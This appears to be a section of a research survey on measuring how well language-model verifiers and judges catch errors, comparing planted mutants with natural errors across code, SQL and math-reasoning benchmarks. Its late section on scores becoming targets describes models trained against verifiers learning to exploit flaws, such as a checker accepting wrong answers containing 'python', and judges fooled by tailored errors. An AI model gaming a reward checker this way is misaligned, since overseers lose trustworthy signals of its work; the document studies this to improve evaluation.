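The best-controlled comparison for language models as verifiers uses hardware code. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a specification and a module written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and asked whether the module met the specification. For each of 42 designs, the benchmark had a correct module, a faulty one that a language model wrote when asked for that design, and a mutant that differed from the correct module by one small edit. In simulation, the correct module passed its tests and the other two failed.

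Twelve models judged all 42 designs. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct modules 22% of the time in the comparison with real bugs and 21% in the comparison with mutants, so a greater tendency to reject modules can't explain why they missed fewer mutants.

Whether this gap is large depends on how the result is used. A kill rate of 98% is close enough to a true rate of 94% for someone who wants a rough idea of a reviewer's ability. But a company that relies on the reviewer to keep bugs out of its chips would let through three times as many bugs as it expected, 6% instead of 2%.

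The 504 judgements of real bugs cover only 42 different bugs, so a few hard designs could account for much of the gap. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, made 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. The other models missed real bugs in 19 of 462 judgements and mutants in 5 of 462.

The gap also depends on the choice of operators. In the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5.0% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, close to the rate for real bugs, but only 0.8% of those made by the other five operators. A tester who used more outcome swaps might have found almost no gap between seeded and real bugs.

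Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code the model generated to look right. Another possibility is that the models remember the correct modules, most of which come from a public benchmark that may be in their training data. A model that remembers the original could notice a changed symbol without working out what the circuit does, but remembering it would help less with a faulty module written from scratch.

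Natural errors can be mislabelled too. Mahmud started with 120 designs and then found six in which the "buggy" module was logically correct and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. These modules were much like equivalent mutants, except that they arose naturally. The models accepted them 59 times out of 72, and the first count treated each acceptance as a missed bug, which accounted for half of all the misses. These false misses also made most models appear to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, which looked like a blind spot.

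Natural bugs also make it harder to tell whether a verifier was right for the right reason, since no one has recorded what the bug is. Mahmud had two models audit 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the main set of 114 real or hand-written bugs. The auditors received the specification, both versions of the module and the output of the failed simulation. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the auditors labelled false. The verifier had identified the real defect in 94% of the verdicts. Llama did much worse, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining only 41%.

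### Wrong answers from a database

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a system that answers questions about databases. GPT-5.1 writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and explains the result. The system then scores the answer and withholds it if the score is too low. The score combines fixed checks, such as whether the tables named in the query exist, with a second model's verdict and how much five separate attempts at the question agree.

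Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error, with 60 examples of each. If an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the wrong result. The system withheld every answer containing one of the four kinds of error that a fixed check covered. It withheld 70 to 90% of those containing the other four kinds, such as answering only part of the question, which it relied on the second model to catch. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had given on its own.

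These figures exaggerate the difference because the system also withholds many correct answers. Even before the errors were planted, it withheld 33 to 42% of the answers chosen for each kind of error. The next table averages the withholding rates for the four kinds of error in each planted group and subtracts the rate for correct answers.

| Errors | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
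|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, covered by a fixed check | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| Planted, left to the second model | 78% | 37% | 41 points |
| Natural | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

The planted rows compare each answer with its own unaltered version. The natural row compares answers to different questions, which is a weaker design, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 41 points to 8. On a second collection of questions, the system withheld 54.8% of natural wrong answers and 49.0% of correct ones, a difference of only about 6 points.

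Much of the gap probably comes from the different mix of errors. Non-existent tables made up an eighth of the planted errors, but GPT-5.1 rarely invents a table. The second model's checks were informative when they fired. For example, answers it flagged as addressing a different question were right only 32.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% overall. But this check and those for bad joins between tables and wrong formulas each fired on at most 5.5% of answers, so most natural errors evidently triggered none of the checks designed to find them.

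Venkat and Anjali describe the typical natural error as a valid query that answers a slightly different question. In their illustrative example, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows that name the state and returns 2, but the true number is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the state column years ago. The table exists, and the query counts the matching rows correctly. A model can also misread a question in the same way on all five attempts, and the agreement between attempts then makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

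Another model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were wrong, and mistakes in its labels would make the system look worse than it is. A rebuilt version of the labeller changed 114 answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. But the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose only from 0.624 to 0.631, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Models that check their own reasoning

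Mahmud's comparison concerns code, and Venkat and Anjali's concerns queries. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning chains but studies self-correction rather than separate verifiers.

The team trained three small models on worked solutions to two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a line flagging the mistake and then by the correct step. To test a trained model, the team gave it a solution that stopped just after an error and checked whether the model's next line flagged the mistake. Some of these errors came from the program that had planted errors for training, and others came from an otherwise identical model trained only on correct solutions.

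| Model and task | Admitted planted errors | Admitted natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the natural multiplication errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it flagged a mistake but did not fix it, it usually repeated the same wrong step.

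The planted multiplication errors looked fairly realistic. The team took 100 natural errors from each twin model and, for each one, had the program produce 10,000 errors at the same step. For 95 to 99% of the natural errors, the program wrote exactly the same wrong line at least once. A set of planted errors can therefore include nearly every mistake a model makes and still be a poor guide, because the mistakes may occur at different steps. The program chose steps at random, whereas a model tends to go wrong at steps that are difficult for it.

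The gap may arise because a model that finds a calculation difficult also finds it difficult to check. Wu and colleagues included Sudoku to test this explanation, since checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding the right one. The gap was just as large in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole cause.

These models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the team trained them on planted errors. A general-purpose model used as a verifier has had no such training, so its gap could be much smaller. The result is most relevant to PRMs trained and tested on errors planted by the same tester.

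However, training on planted errors can carry over to natural ones. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in mathematical solutions, had a stronger model write an analysis of each step, and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on the results. The verifier scored 72.3 on the natural errors in ProcessBench, higher than all but one of the ten larger PRMs they list. The written analyses may have helped it learn to check the reasoning instead of recognising a style of error.

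### Text that supports the error

A natural error often comes with text that makes it look reasonable. Suppose a model misreads the pen problem and takes "15 of the pens are faulty" to mean 15 *per cent* of them:

- Step 1: 12 × 8 = 96, so the shop receives 96 pens.
- Step 2: 15% of 96 is 14.4, so about 14 pens are faulty and 82 can be sold.
- Step 3: 82 × 2 = 164, so it takes 164 dollars.

All the calculations are correct, the rounding removes the fraction of a pen, and the answer is close to the right one, so a verifier has to return to the problem to find the mistake. In the mutant that reads "96 + 15 = 111, so it has 111 pens to sell", the shop has more pens to sell than it received. Changing one sign turned a correct argument for subtracting the faulty pens into one that makes little sense.

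Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, describe the same pattern in their case studies. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Weak models more often contradict themselves, which the verifier can flag.

Many natural errors in advanced mathematics are also omissions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from solutions to Olympiad problems, and one verifier accepted both solutions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out.

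One way to plant an error that the rest of the chain supports is to change the problem, have a model solve the changed version, and present that solution with the original problem. The pen chain above, for example, could be a correct solution to a problem in which 15% of the pens are faulty. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar by changing the numbers in a question and leaving the chain unchanged. The label is still exact because the tester knows which fact the solution gets wrong, though finding the first faulty step may take some work.

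### Weak models make easier errors

A set of natural errors also depends on which models produced it. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages, and then had each model judge solutions by all 15. To compare the wrong solutions fairly, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each model.

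On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Solutions were judged by their final answers, so this result doesn't show whether verifiers found the faulty step. Still, the drop is larger than many of the gaps between planted and natural errors. A verifier's kill rate on one model's natural errors can therefore be as misleading about another model's errors as its kill rate on mutants.

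The natural bugs in *RTLReviewBench* came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are old by now. Newer models may write bugs that are harder to spot, which would make the gap between real bugs and mutants wider than 5.6% against 1.8%.

ProcessBench has the same limitation. Its 3,400 solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models made it a large advance in 2024 over earlier tests of natural errors. Zheng and colleagues point out that the PRM800K test data had only 90 complete solutions suitable for the same task. But the models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are far weaker than today's, and the solutions the team discarded for lack of agreement probably contained some of the subtlest errors.

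*Hard2Verify* uses newer and harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 from ten recent Olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and reviewers checked the labels three times. The final labels mark 780 steps as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got every step right in only 4 of its 72 solutions.

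Verifiers that did well on ProcessBench did badly here. When naming the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. Both tests use natural errors and the same scoring formula, which combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. Harder problems may explain part of the fall, but Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct solutions and had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The strength of the models that wrote the solutions may therefore matter more.

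The *Hard2Verify* results fit this explanation when split by which model wrote the solution. Three models wrote the solutions and also served as verifiers. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini's errors, so Gemini's difficulty with its own errors cannot come only from checking its own work.

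Two of the judges that Mittal and Arike tested on planted errors also appear in Pandit and colleagues' *Hard2Verify*. That paper reports the average and the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps flagged. Those two figures are enough to calculate both rates.

| Judge | Errors | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
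| GPT-4.1 | Planted | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | Natural | about 14% | about 2% | about 1.0 |
| o4-mini | Planted | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 |
| o4-mini | Natural | about 52% | about 3% | about 2.0 |

Both judges report errors less readily in *Hard2Verify*, but their sensitivity, d′, also falls. These figures can't show how much of the fall is due to the errors being natural, because other things differ too. The natural errors are in strong models' solutions to Olympiad problems, while the planted ones are in solutions to easier problems, and the judges had different instructions. *Hard2Verify* also counts a step as wrong if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake, so a judge that assesses each step on its own will appear to miss many errors. Still, the figures show that someone who assumed GPT-4.1 would catch 83% of errors in general could be badly wrong.

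### Comparing the rankings

If a tester only wants to choose the best verifier, it doesn't matter if every verifier's score falls, as long as their order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues list results for 16 verifiers on both PRMBench, which has planted errors, and ProcessBench. This table shows eight of those verifiers.

| Verifier | Planted (*PRMBench*) | Natural (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|
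| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.89 across all 16 verifiers, where 1 would mean the same order, and 0.84 without the three that are versions of GPRM. This is good evidence that the benchmarks rank verifiers in broadly the same order. A verifier's readiness to object doesn't fully explain the agreement, because both benchmarks penalise false alarms.

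The agreement is weaker among verifiers with similar PRMBench scores, which a tester might struggle to choose between. Seven of the 16 score between 63 and 69 on PRMBench, but their ProcessBench scores range from 42 to 88, and the rank correlation for these seven is only about 0.5. Much of the overall agreement comes from old PRMs that do badly on both benchmarks.

The largest disagreement involves Skywork-PRM-7B, which ranks eighth on planted errors and thirteenth on natural ones, while QwQ ranks tenth on planted errors and sixth on natural ones. QwQ also leads Skywork by 78.7 to 53.6 on the part of ProcessBench drawn from MATH, the collection that *PRMBench* uses, so Skywork's especially poor results on ProcessBench's many Olympiad problems don't explain the reversal. Skywork's score on *PRMBench* is uncertain, however, and the lower figure on the public leaderboard would put it last, much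 closer to its place on natural errors.

Training data may explain some of the other differences. All three versions of GPRM were trained on planted errors, and two also on hard examples from PRM800K, the source of the chains in *PRMBench*. GPRM-14B beats o1-mini by 6 points on planted errors but trails it by 12 on natural ones.

Four PRMs scored on both *PRMBench* and *Hard2Verify* provide a small further check. They rank in the same order on planted errors (*PRMBench*) and on finding the first natural error (*Hard2Verify*): Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, its 7B version, Skywork-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B. But the gap between the two 7B models is only 0.4 points on planted errors (65.5 and 65.1), compared with 24.1 points on natural ones (32.5 and 8.4).

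In *RTLReviewBench*, ranking the 12 models by overall accuracy gives almost the same order on mutants as on real bugs, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. This is weak evidence about detection, because both comparisons include the same correct modules, and wrongly rejecting those was by far the most common mistake. When only missed bugs are counted, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Eleven of the models missed at most one mutant, so the mutants were too easy to distinguish the models. The correlation that Delcourt and colleagues found for class diagrams is also weak evidence, because it rests on only six judges.

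None of these comparisons tests coupling, because that would require each verifier's verdicts on individual errors. A tester could use the overlap formula from software testing, with verifiers in place of tests. The tester would repair a chain that contains a natural error, plant an error in the repaired version, and run ten verifiers on both faulty chains. If eight verifiers flag the planted error and only two, both among those eight, flag the natural one, the overlap is 2/√(8 × 2), or 0.5. Repeating this for each operator would show which kinds of planted error best predict whether verifiers detect natural ones.

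### What planted errors make possible

Planted errors are faster to label than natural ones and easier to keep current. Labelling the natural errors in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, and new models can make those errors outdated within a year. A program can plant thousands of labelled errors in the latest model's chains in an afternoon.

The type of a planted error is also known, so one can count how many errors of each type a verifier misses. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their experts to classify the errors in ProcessBench, which they considered impractical. The labels therefore can't show whether a verifier that does badly on ProcessBench overlooks false calculations, missing conditions or misread questions.

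The case for planting errors is strongest when the errors are rare. If a dangerous kind of mistake occurs in one chain in a thousand, a tester would need to label about 100,000 natural chains to find 100 examples. The 100% detection rate that Venkat and Anjali found for non-existent tables is also useful for this reason. It shows that the check will work on the rare occasions when the model invents a table, though it provides almost no information about the model's usual mistakes.

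Planting errors also lets the tester cover every type equally, whereas natural errors would be unevenly distributed. Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, present PRMBench-V, a benchmark for PRMs that check reasoning about images as well as text. It has one test case for each combination of 907 questions and nine error types, for a total of 8,163.

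Chan and colleagues also report that PRMs' scores on PRMBench-V had a correlation of 0.86 with the improvement the PRMs brought to other tasks. This is the most direct evidence that such scores can predict practical value. It is more useful than agreement with another benchmark, because a PRM can only improve a model's results by telling the model's own good chains from its bad ones.

The team tested more than 15 models. If the 0.86 correlation covers about that many, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. A correlation this high can also come mostly from the difference between very weak and very strong PRMs, as it partly does for *PRMBench* and ProcessBench. Someone choosing between two PRMs with similar scores would still do well to try both on a few hundred natural chains from the model they plan to check.

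## What a single score hides and what can be inferred from it

A kill rate is an average over all the errors in a test, so it depends on how many of each type the tester planted. Two testers can run the same two verifiers, count everything correctly and still disagree about which verifier is better.

### How the mix of errors decides the result

Suppose verifier A catches 95% of arithmetic errors and 40% of omissions, while verifier B catches 80% of arithmetic errors and 70% of omissions. In a test with four arithmetic errors for every omission, A's kill rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, and B's is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78%. Both rates would change with a different mix of errors.

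| Arithmetic errors to omissions | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 84% | 78% |
| 2 to 1 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 to 7 | 56.5% | 73% |

A scripted test will probably favour A, because changed numbers are much easier to produce in bulk than valid omissions.

Gaps this large occur in practice. In one condition of *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, paired discrimination was 83 to 93 points for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but 45 to 74 points for missing steps and misused evidence. A tester could have reported almost any average between 45 and 93 by choosing the mix of errors. The researchers had predicted that judges would spot missing actions more easily than wrong values, so even experts can misjudge which operators are hard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes another clinical judge that responded about half as strongly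 to deletions as to altered text in all three languages tested.

An average also combines different kinds of miss. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed in the clinical study, the judge acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record but decided that it didn't matter. A clearer prompt might fix this, but a judge that never noticed the error needs a different remedy.

### Reweighting by natural frequencies

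If the tester knows how common each type of error is in real use, the remedy is simple. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the kill rates for each type, and w₁, w₂ and so on the shares of natural errors that belong to each type. Then

**expected kill rate = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …**

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) points out that a partial mutation score is meaningful only to the extent that the frequencies of the mutants match those of real faults. It calls that assumption implausible and advises testers to try to kill every mutant in a sample instead. This is good advice for a test suite, which a developer can extend until it kills them all. Few verifiers will ever catch every injected error, so their testers have to consider how often each kind of error occurs in real reasoning chains.

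The log of errors that the verifier has already found gives a biased estimate of how often each type of error occurs. Suppose a model makes 300 arithmetic errors and 700 omissions, and verifier A checks its work.

| | Natural errors | Found by A | Share of A's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 300 | 285 | 50.4% |
| Omissions | 700 | 280 | 49.6% |

A tester who used the shares in the log as weights would expect A to catch about 68% of errors, but it catches 56.5%. The estimate is too high because the errors missing from the log are mostly ones that A is bad at catching.

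Dividing each count by its kill rate corrects the bias. Here 285 / 0.95 = 300 and 280 / 0.40 = 700. This works only if, for both omissions and arithmetic errors, the verifier catches natural ones as often as planted ones. It also can't recover a type of error that the verifier never catches, because none appear in the log. Adding more verifiers helps less than hoped, since they tend to miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

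A better method is to have people read a random sample of chains, chosen without regard to the verifier's verdicts, but this takes a lot of reading. If 5% of chains contain an error, reading 1,000 chains yields about 50 errors, and an estimate that 70% of them are omissions would still have a margin of error of about 13 points.

Choosing between verifiers doesn't require exact weights. A is ahead of B whenever more than two-thirds of natural errors are arithmetic, so a rough estimate of that share may be enough.

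Weighting error types correctly doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because errors of the same type can differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues adjusted the frequencies of their planted multiplication errors to get the best results from a separate model, but the models they trained still recognised planted errors more often than natural ones.

### Many mutants, one check

A test can contain many edits that a verifier catches in the same way. Suppose a tester plants 80 false calculations, 10 swapped quantities and 10 dropped conditions. A program that only redoes the calculations has a kill rate of 80%, though it can detect just one of the three types. If the tester adds another 100 false calculations, the program's kill rate rises to 90%. Pitest's *less is more*, a blog post from the makers of a mutation testing tool, similarly warns that a software developer can raise the mutation score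 just by switching on more operators.

Software testers call the extra mutants redundant and identify them by subsumption. One mutant subsumes another if at least one test kills the first and every test that kills the first also kills the second. Any suite that kills the first therefore also kills the second, so including the second only increases the count.

Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, give an example with ten mutants and four tests. They exclude one mutant because no test kills it. One test kills seven of the remaining nine, a score of 0.78. But any suite that kills three particular mutants will kill all nine. The paper calls these three dominators because no other mutant subsumes them. The same test kills only one of the three, so its score on the dominators is 0.33.

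Redundancy is much greater in real programs. Across seven small C programs, the team's tool made an average of about 4,850 mutants per program, of which only 41 were dominators. This changes how to read the older finding that five operators were nearly as effective as 22, because that finding relied on the share of all mutants killed. When Kurtz and colleagues repeated the exercise with the nearest equivalents of those operators, the tests again killed over 90% of all mutants, but only 63 to 79% of the dominators.

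Redundant mutants can also change the outcome of a comparison if one test method gains its lead on them. *Mutation Testing Advances*, a survey by Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), reports an estimate that redundant mutants have a more than 60% chance of compromising the conclusions of an arbitrary experiment.

However, removing redundant mutants doesn't necessarily make the score a better guide to real faults. P. Zhang and colleagues compared several measures of a test suite with its success on real faults, and the ordinary mutation score and the score without redundant mutants both performed best. Using mutants in place of real faults overestimated the suites' effectiveness by more than 20%.

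Whether a verifier's score should weight error types by how often they occur naturally depends on what the tester wants to know. If a test covers three types of error, but 80% of a model's natural errors are false calculations, a program that only redoes calculations could catch 80% of the model's errors. A score of one type out of three would then be misleadingly low. That score is more useful for finding out how many kinds of checking a verifier can do.

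A tester could look for redundant mutants by running a panel of verifiers in place of tests. If every verifier that catches mutant X also catches mutant Y, Y is redundant for that panel. But language models' verdicts vary from run to run, and one chance miss of Y would hide the redundancy. It is simpler to group the mutants by the check they require, such as redoing a calculation or rereading the problem, and report a kill rate for each group.

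### Several mutants from one chain

Making ten mutants from each base chain takes much less work than finding ten times as many chains, but it provides less information than making the same number of mutants from separate chains. If a chain is long or about an unfamiliar subject, a verifier may miss most of the errors planted in it. If the verifier mistakes an odd phrase in the original chain for an error, it may flag every mutant that contains the phrase.

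Suppose a tester makes ten mutants from each of five chains. The verifier catches all ten in four of the chains and none in the fifth, so its kill rate is 80%. The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval around this rate without assuming a bell curve. It draws 50 mutants at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the kill rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, which here is 68 to 90%.

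That interval is far too narrow because it is calculated as if there were 50 separate pieces of evidence, when there are really five. The computer should instead draw five whole chains at random, again allowing repeats, and include all ten mutants from each. Some samples will include the difficult chain two or three times, and others will leave it out. This gives an interval of 40% to 100%. Five chains are too few for a trustworthy interval by any simple method, but this wider one better reflects the tester's uncertainty.

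Most cases are less extreme. The correlation ρ between verdicts on mutants of the same chain runs from 0, if they are unrelated, to 1, if they always agree. With M mutants in total and m from each chain, the mutants are worth about as much as

**M / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent ones. The next table applies this to a kill rate of 80% on 1,000 mutants, ten from each of 100 chains.

| Correlation within a chain | Equivalent number of independent mutants | Margin of error |
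|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 0.3 | 270 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 7.8 points |

Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of this kind for programs that check final answers. When a model answered the same question eight times, the checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts provided less information than two independent ones would. The correlation may differ for mutants of the same chain, but the tester can calculate it from the verdicts.

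*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make the same adjustment with a formula instead of resampling. They suit tests with many base chains, like the one by Taşaltı and colleagues, who made four altered copies of each of 720 solutions. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. It finds that clustered standard errors also fail on such small tests, and that a Bayesian method that models the differences between groups does better.

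To compare two verifiers, the tester should run both on the same chains and compute the difference between their kill rates in each resample. If both tend to miss errors in the same chains, much of the variation cancels, and the interval for the difference can be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

The same problem arises if an operator reuses a few fixed phrases, like the invented promises in Mohammadi's support-desk test. Resampling by customer record would not reveal this, because the repetition is in the planted text.

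### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a verifier has missed. Harlan Mills proposed the method for software in the 1970s, adapting a technique that biologists use to count animals. *Fault-Based Testing* gives an example in which wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and return them to their lake. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. Since they caught 1 in 20 of the tagged fish, they probably caught about 1 in 20 of the untagged ones, which would put the number of untagged chub in the lake at about 6,000.

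To apply this to a batch of unchecked reasoning chains, the tester plants S errors in the batch and runs the verifier, which finds s of them. It also finds n natural errors, out of an unknown total N. If the verifier finds the same share of both kinds, then s/S = n/N, and

**N = nS / s**

Suppose the verifier finds 45 of 50 planted errors and 18 natural ones. The estimated total is 18 × 50 / 45 = 20 natural errors, which leaves 2 undetected. A person has to confirm the 18 first, because any false alarms among them would raise the estimate.

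The estimate is less precise than it looks. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for it. If we treat the errors found as a random draw from all the errors in the batch, these numbers give a 95% interval of 0 to 8 remaining errors.

But that interval is valid only if the verifier catches natural errors as often as planted ones, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. If the verifier catches natural errors half as often, it found 45% of them instead of 90%. There are then 18 / 0.45 = 40 natural errors in total, and the verifier missed 22 of them. The next table shows other possibilities.

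| Natural errors caught, relative to planted ones | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 20 | 2 |
| Three-quarters as often | about 27 | about 9 |
| Half as often | 40 | 22 |
| A quarter as often | 80 | 62 |

*Fault-Based Testing* compares this mistake to tagging chub to count the trout in the same lake. If trout are harder to catch than chub, the estimate will be too low no matter how many chub are tagged.

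An early experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. The researchers measured how long each version ran before it failed. They could make seeded errors as hard to find as they liked, but the difficulty varied from error to error. Natural errors also varied widely, which the researchers counted in favour of the method. However, a tester who can choose how hard the seeded errors are to find can also get almost any estimate of how many natural errors remain.

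The textbook adds that software testers can't easily measure the difference, because they already know about any fault they have found. Someone testing a verifier can collect natural errors that experts have labelled, run the verifier on them without revealing the labels, and compare the result with its kill rate on planted errors. If it catches 60% of the natural errors and 90% of the planted ones, the tester can replace the 90% in Mills's calculation with 60%. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the labelled errors resemble those in the new batch.

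### When the score becomes a target

A score usually means less once developers start trying to raise it. The mildest case is fixing a verifier after looking at the errors it missed. In *EnterpriseSynth*, Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026) built a rule-based verifier for the calls that AI agents make to other software. They planted four types of error: a wrong method, a missing parameter, an invalid address and a parameter of the wrong type. At first the verifier caught 57 to 80% of them. After they fixed faults in the verifier, in the program that read the specifications and in the program that planted the errors, the verifier caught 98% (43 of 44).

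The fixes were real improvements. For one service, the program recognised 1,721 required parameters after the fix, up from 67. But the 98% is the score of a verifier that had been repaired until it caught these four types of error. It also doesn't measure whether the verifier catches a value that has the right type but is wrong, such as another customer's account number. Such errors may be common. In another part of the study, an agent's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 21.3% when the test checked the parameters and their values as well as where the agent sent each call.

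Training a verifier on planted errors carries a greater risk, because the verifier may learn patterns specific to the method that planted them. If a script always changes one number and leaves the later steps alone, the verifier can learn to look for two lines that disagree. If a language model writes the errors, the verifier may learn phrases that model often uses. A verifier that relies on either pattern will still score well on new chains if the test uses the same operators. The tester should therefore keep some operators entirely out of training, along with the model that wrote their errors, and report the kill rate on those errors separately.

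The problem is worst when the verifier's verdicts are used as the reward for training another model. Suppose half of that model's wrong chains contain arithmetic errors and half contain omissions. Verifier A accepts 5% of the arithmetic errors and 60% of the omissions, so about 92% of the rewarded wrong chains contain omissions. Training makes rewarded chains more likely. If omissions grow to 90% of the model's errors, A's kill rate falls from 67.5% to 45.5%, although A hasn't changed.

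Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifiers used to reward models during training, and concluded that the rate of a verifier's mistakes matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions at random, and the model's final accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Random mistakes aren't always harmless, however, as another model collapsed at 30%. In a different study, researchers gave an otherwise sound checker a flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

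A test with planted errors could easily miss a flaw that makes a checker accept faulty reasoning when it contains a particular word. Unless one of the altered chains happened to contain that word, the checker would reject them all and score 100%.

The review also cites Tiwari and colleagues, who found that rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed their PRM scores. But when they trained a model with a PRM as the reward, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the model's answers. The PRM's sensitivity to style was too small to matter on ordinary text, but the model learned to exploit it during training.

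Accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to a verifier's usefulness as a reward. One verifier in the review was far more accurate than another on fixed answers, yet training with it improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the trained model's own answers, at both the start and the end of training. They note that researchers have rarely done this for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, so it is still unclear how much those verifiers' error rates change during training.

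*Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that judges miss errors tailored to them more often than untailored ones, so a verifier's kill rate on a fixed set of operators can't be used to bound its worst-case performance.

### What to report

Papadakis and colleagues give software researchers a checklist for experiments that use mutants, partly because more than a quarter of the studies they surveyed left out basic details of the tool. Gupta and Joshi propose a similar list for verifiers used as rewards. Much of both lists also applies to planted errors in reasoning chains.

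| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Model and version, full prompt, any threshold, and how often it returned no usable verdict |
| Base chains | Source, number, how the tester checked them, and whether the verifier may have trained on them |
| Operators | The exact rule or prompt for each, and whether the edit carries through to later steps |
| Valid mutants | Who confirmed the errors, by what standard of proof, and how many mutants they rejected or found ambiguous |
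| Catches | Whether any objection counts, or only one that names the right step or fault |
| Results | Caught and total mutants for each operator, before any average |
| False alarms | Flag rates on the base chains and on harmless edits |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling whole chains, and the number of runs |
| Weights | The mix behind any overall score, and the evidence for it |
| Development | Which operators the developers used for training or tuning |
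| Natural errors | The kill rate on a labelled sample, or a statement that there isn't one |

Some of these details can change the result more than the choice of verifier does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study that ran one judge on the same 100 clinical notes with two definitions of an invented claim. The measured rate of invention was 35.2% with one definition and 9.1% with the other. The source of the base chains also matters, because several tests take their "correct" chains from PRM800K, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in that dataset are wrong.

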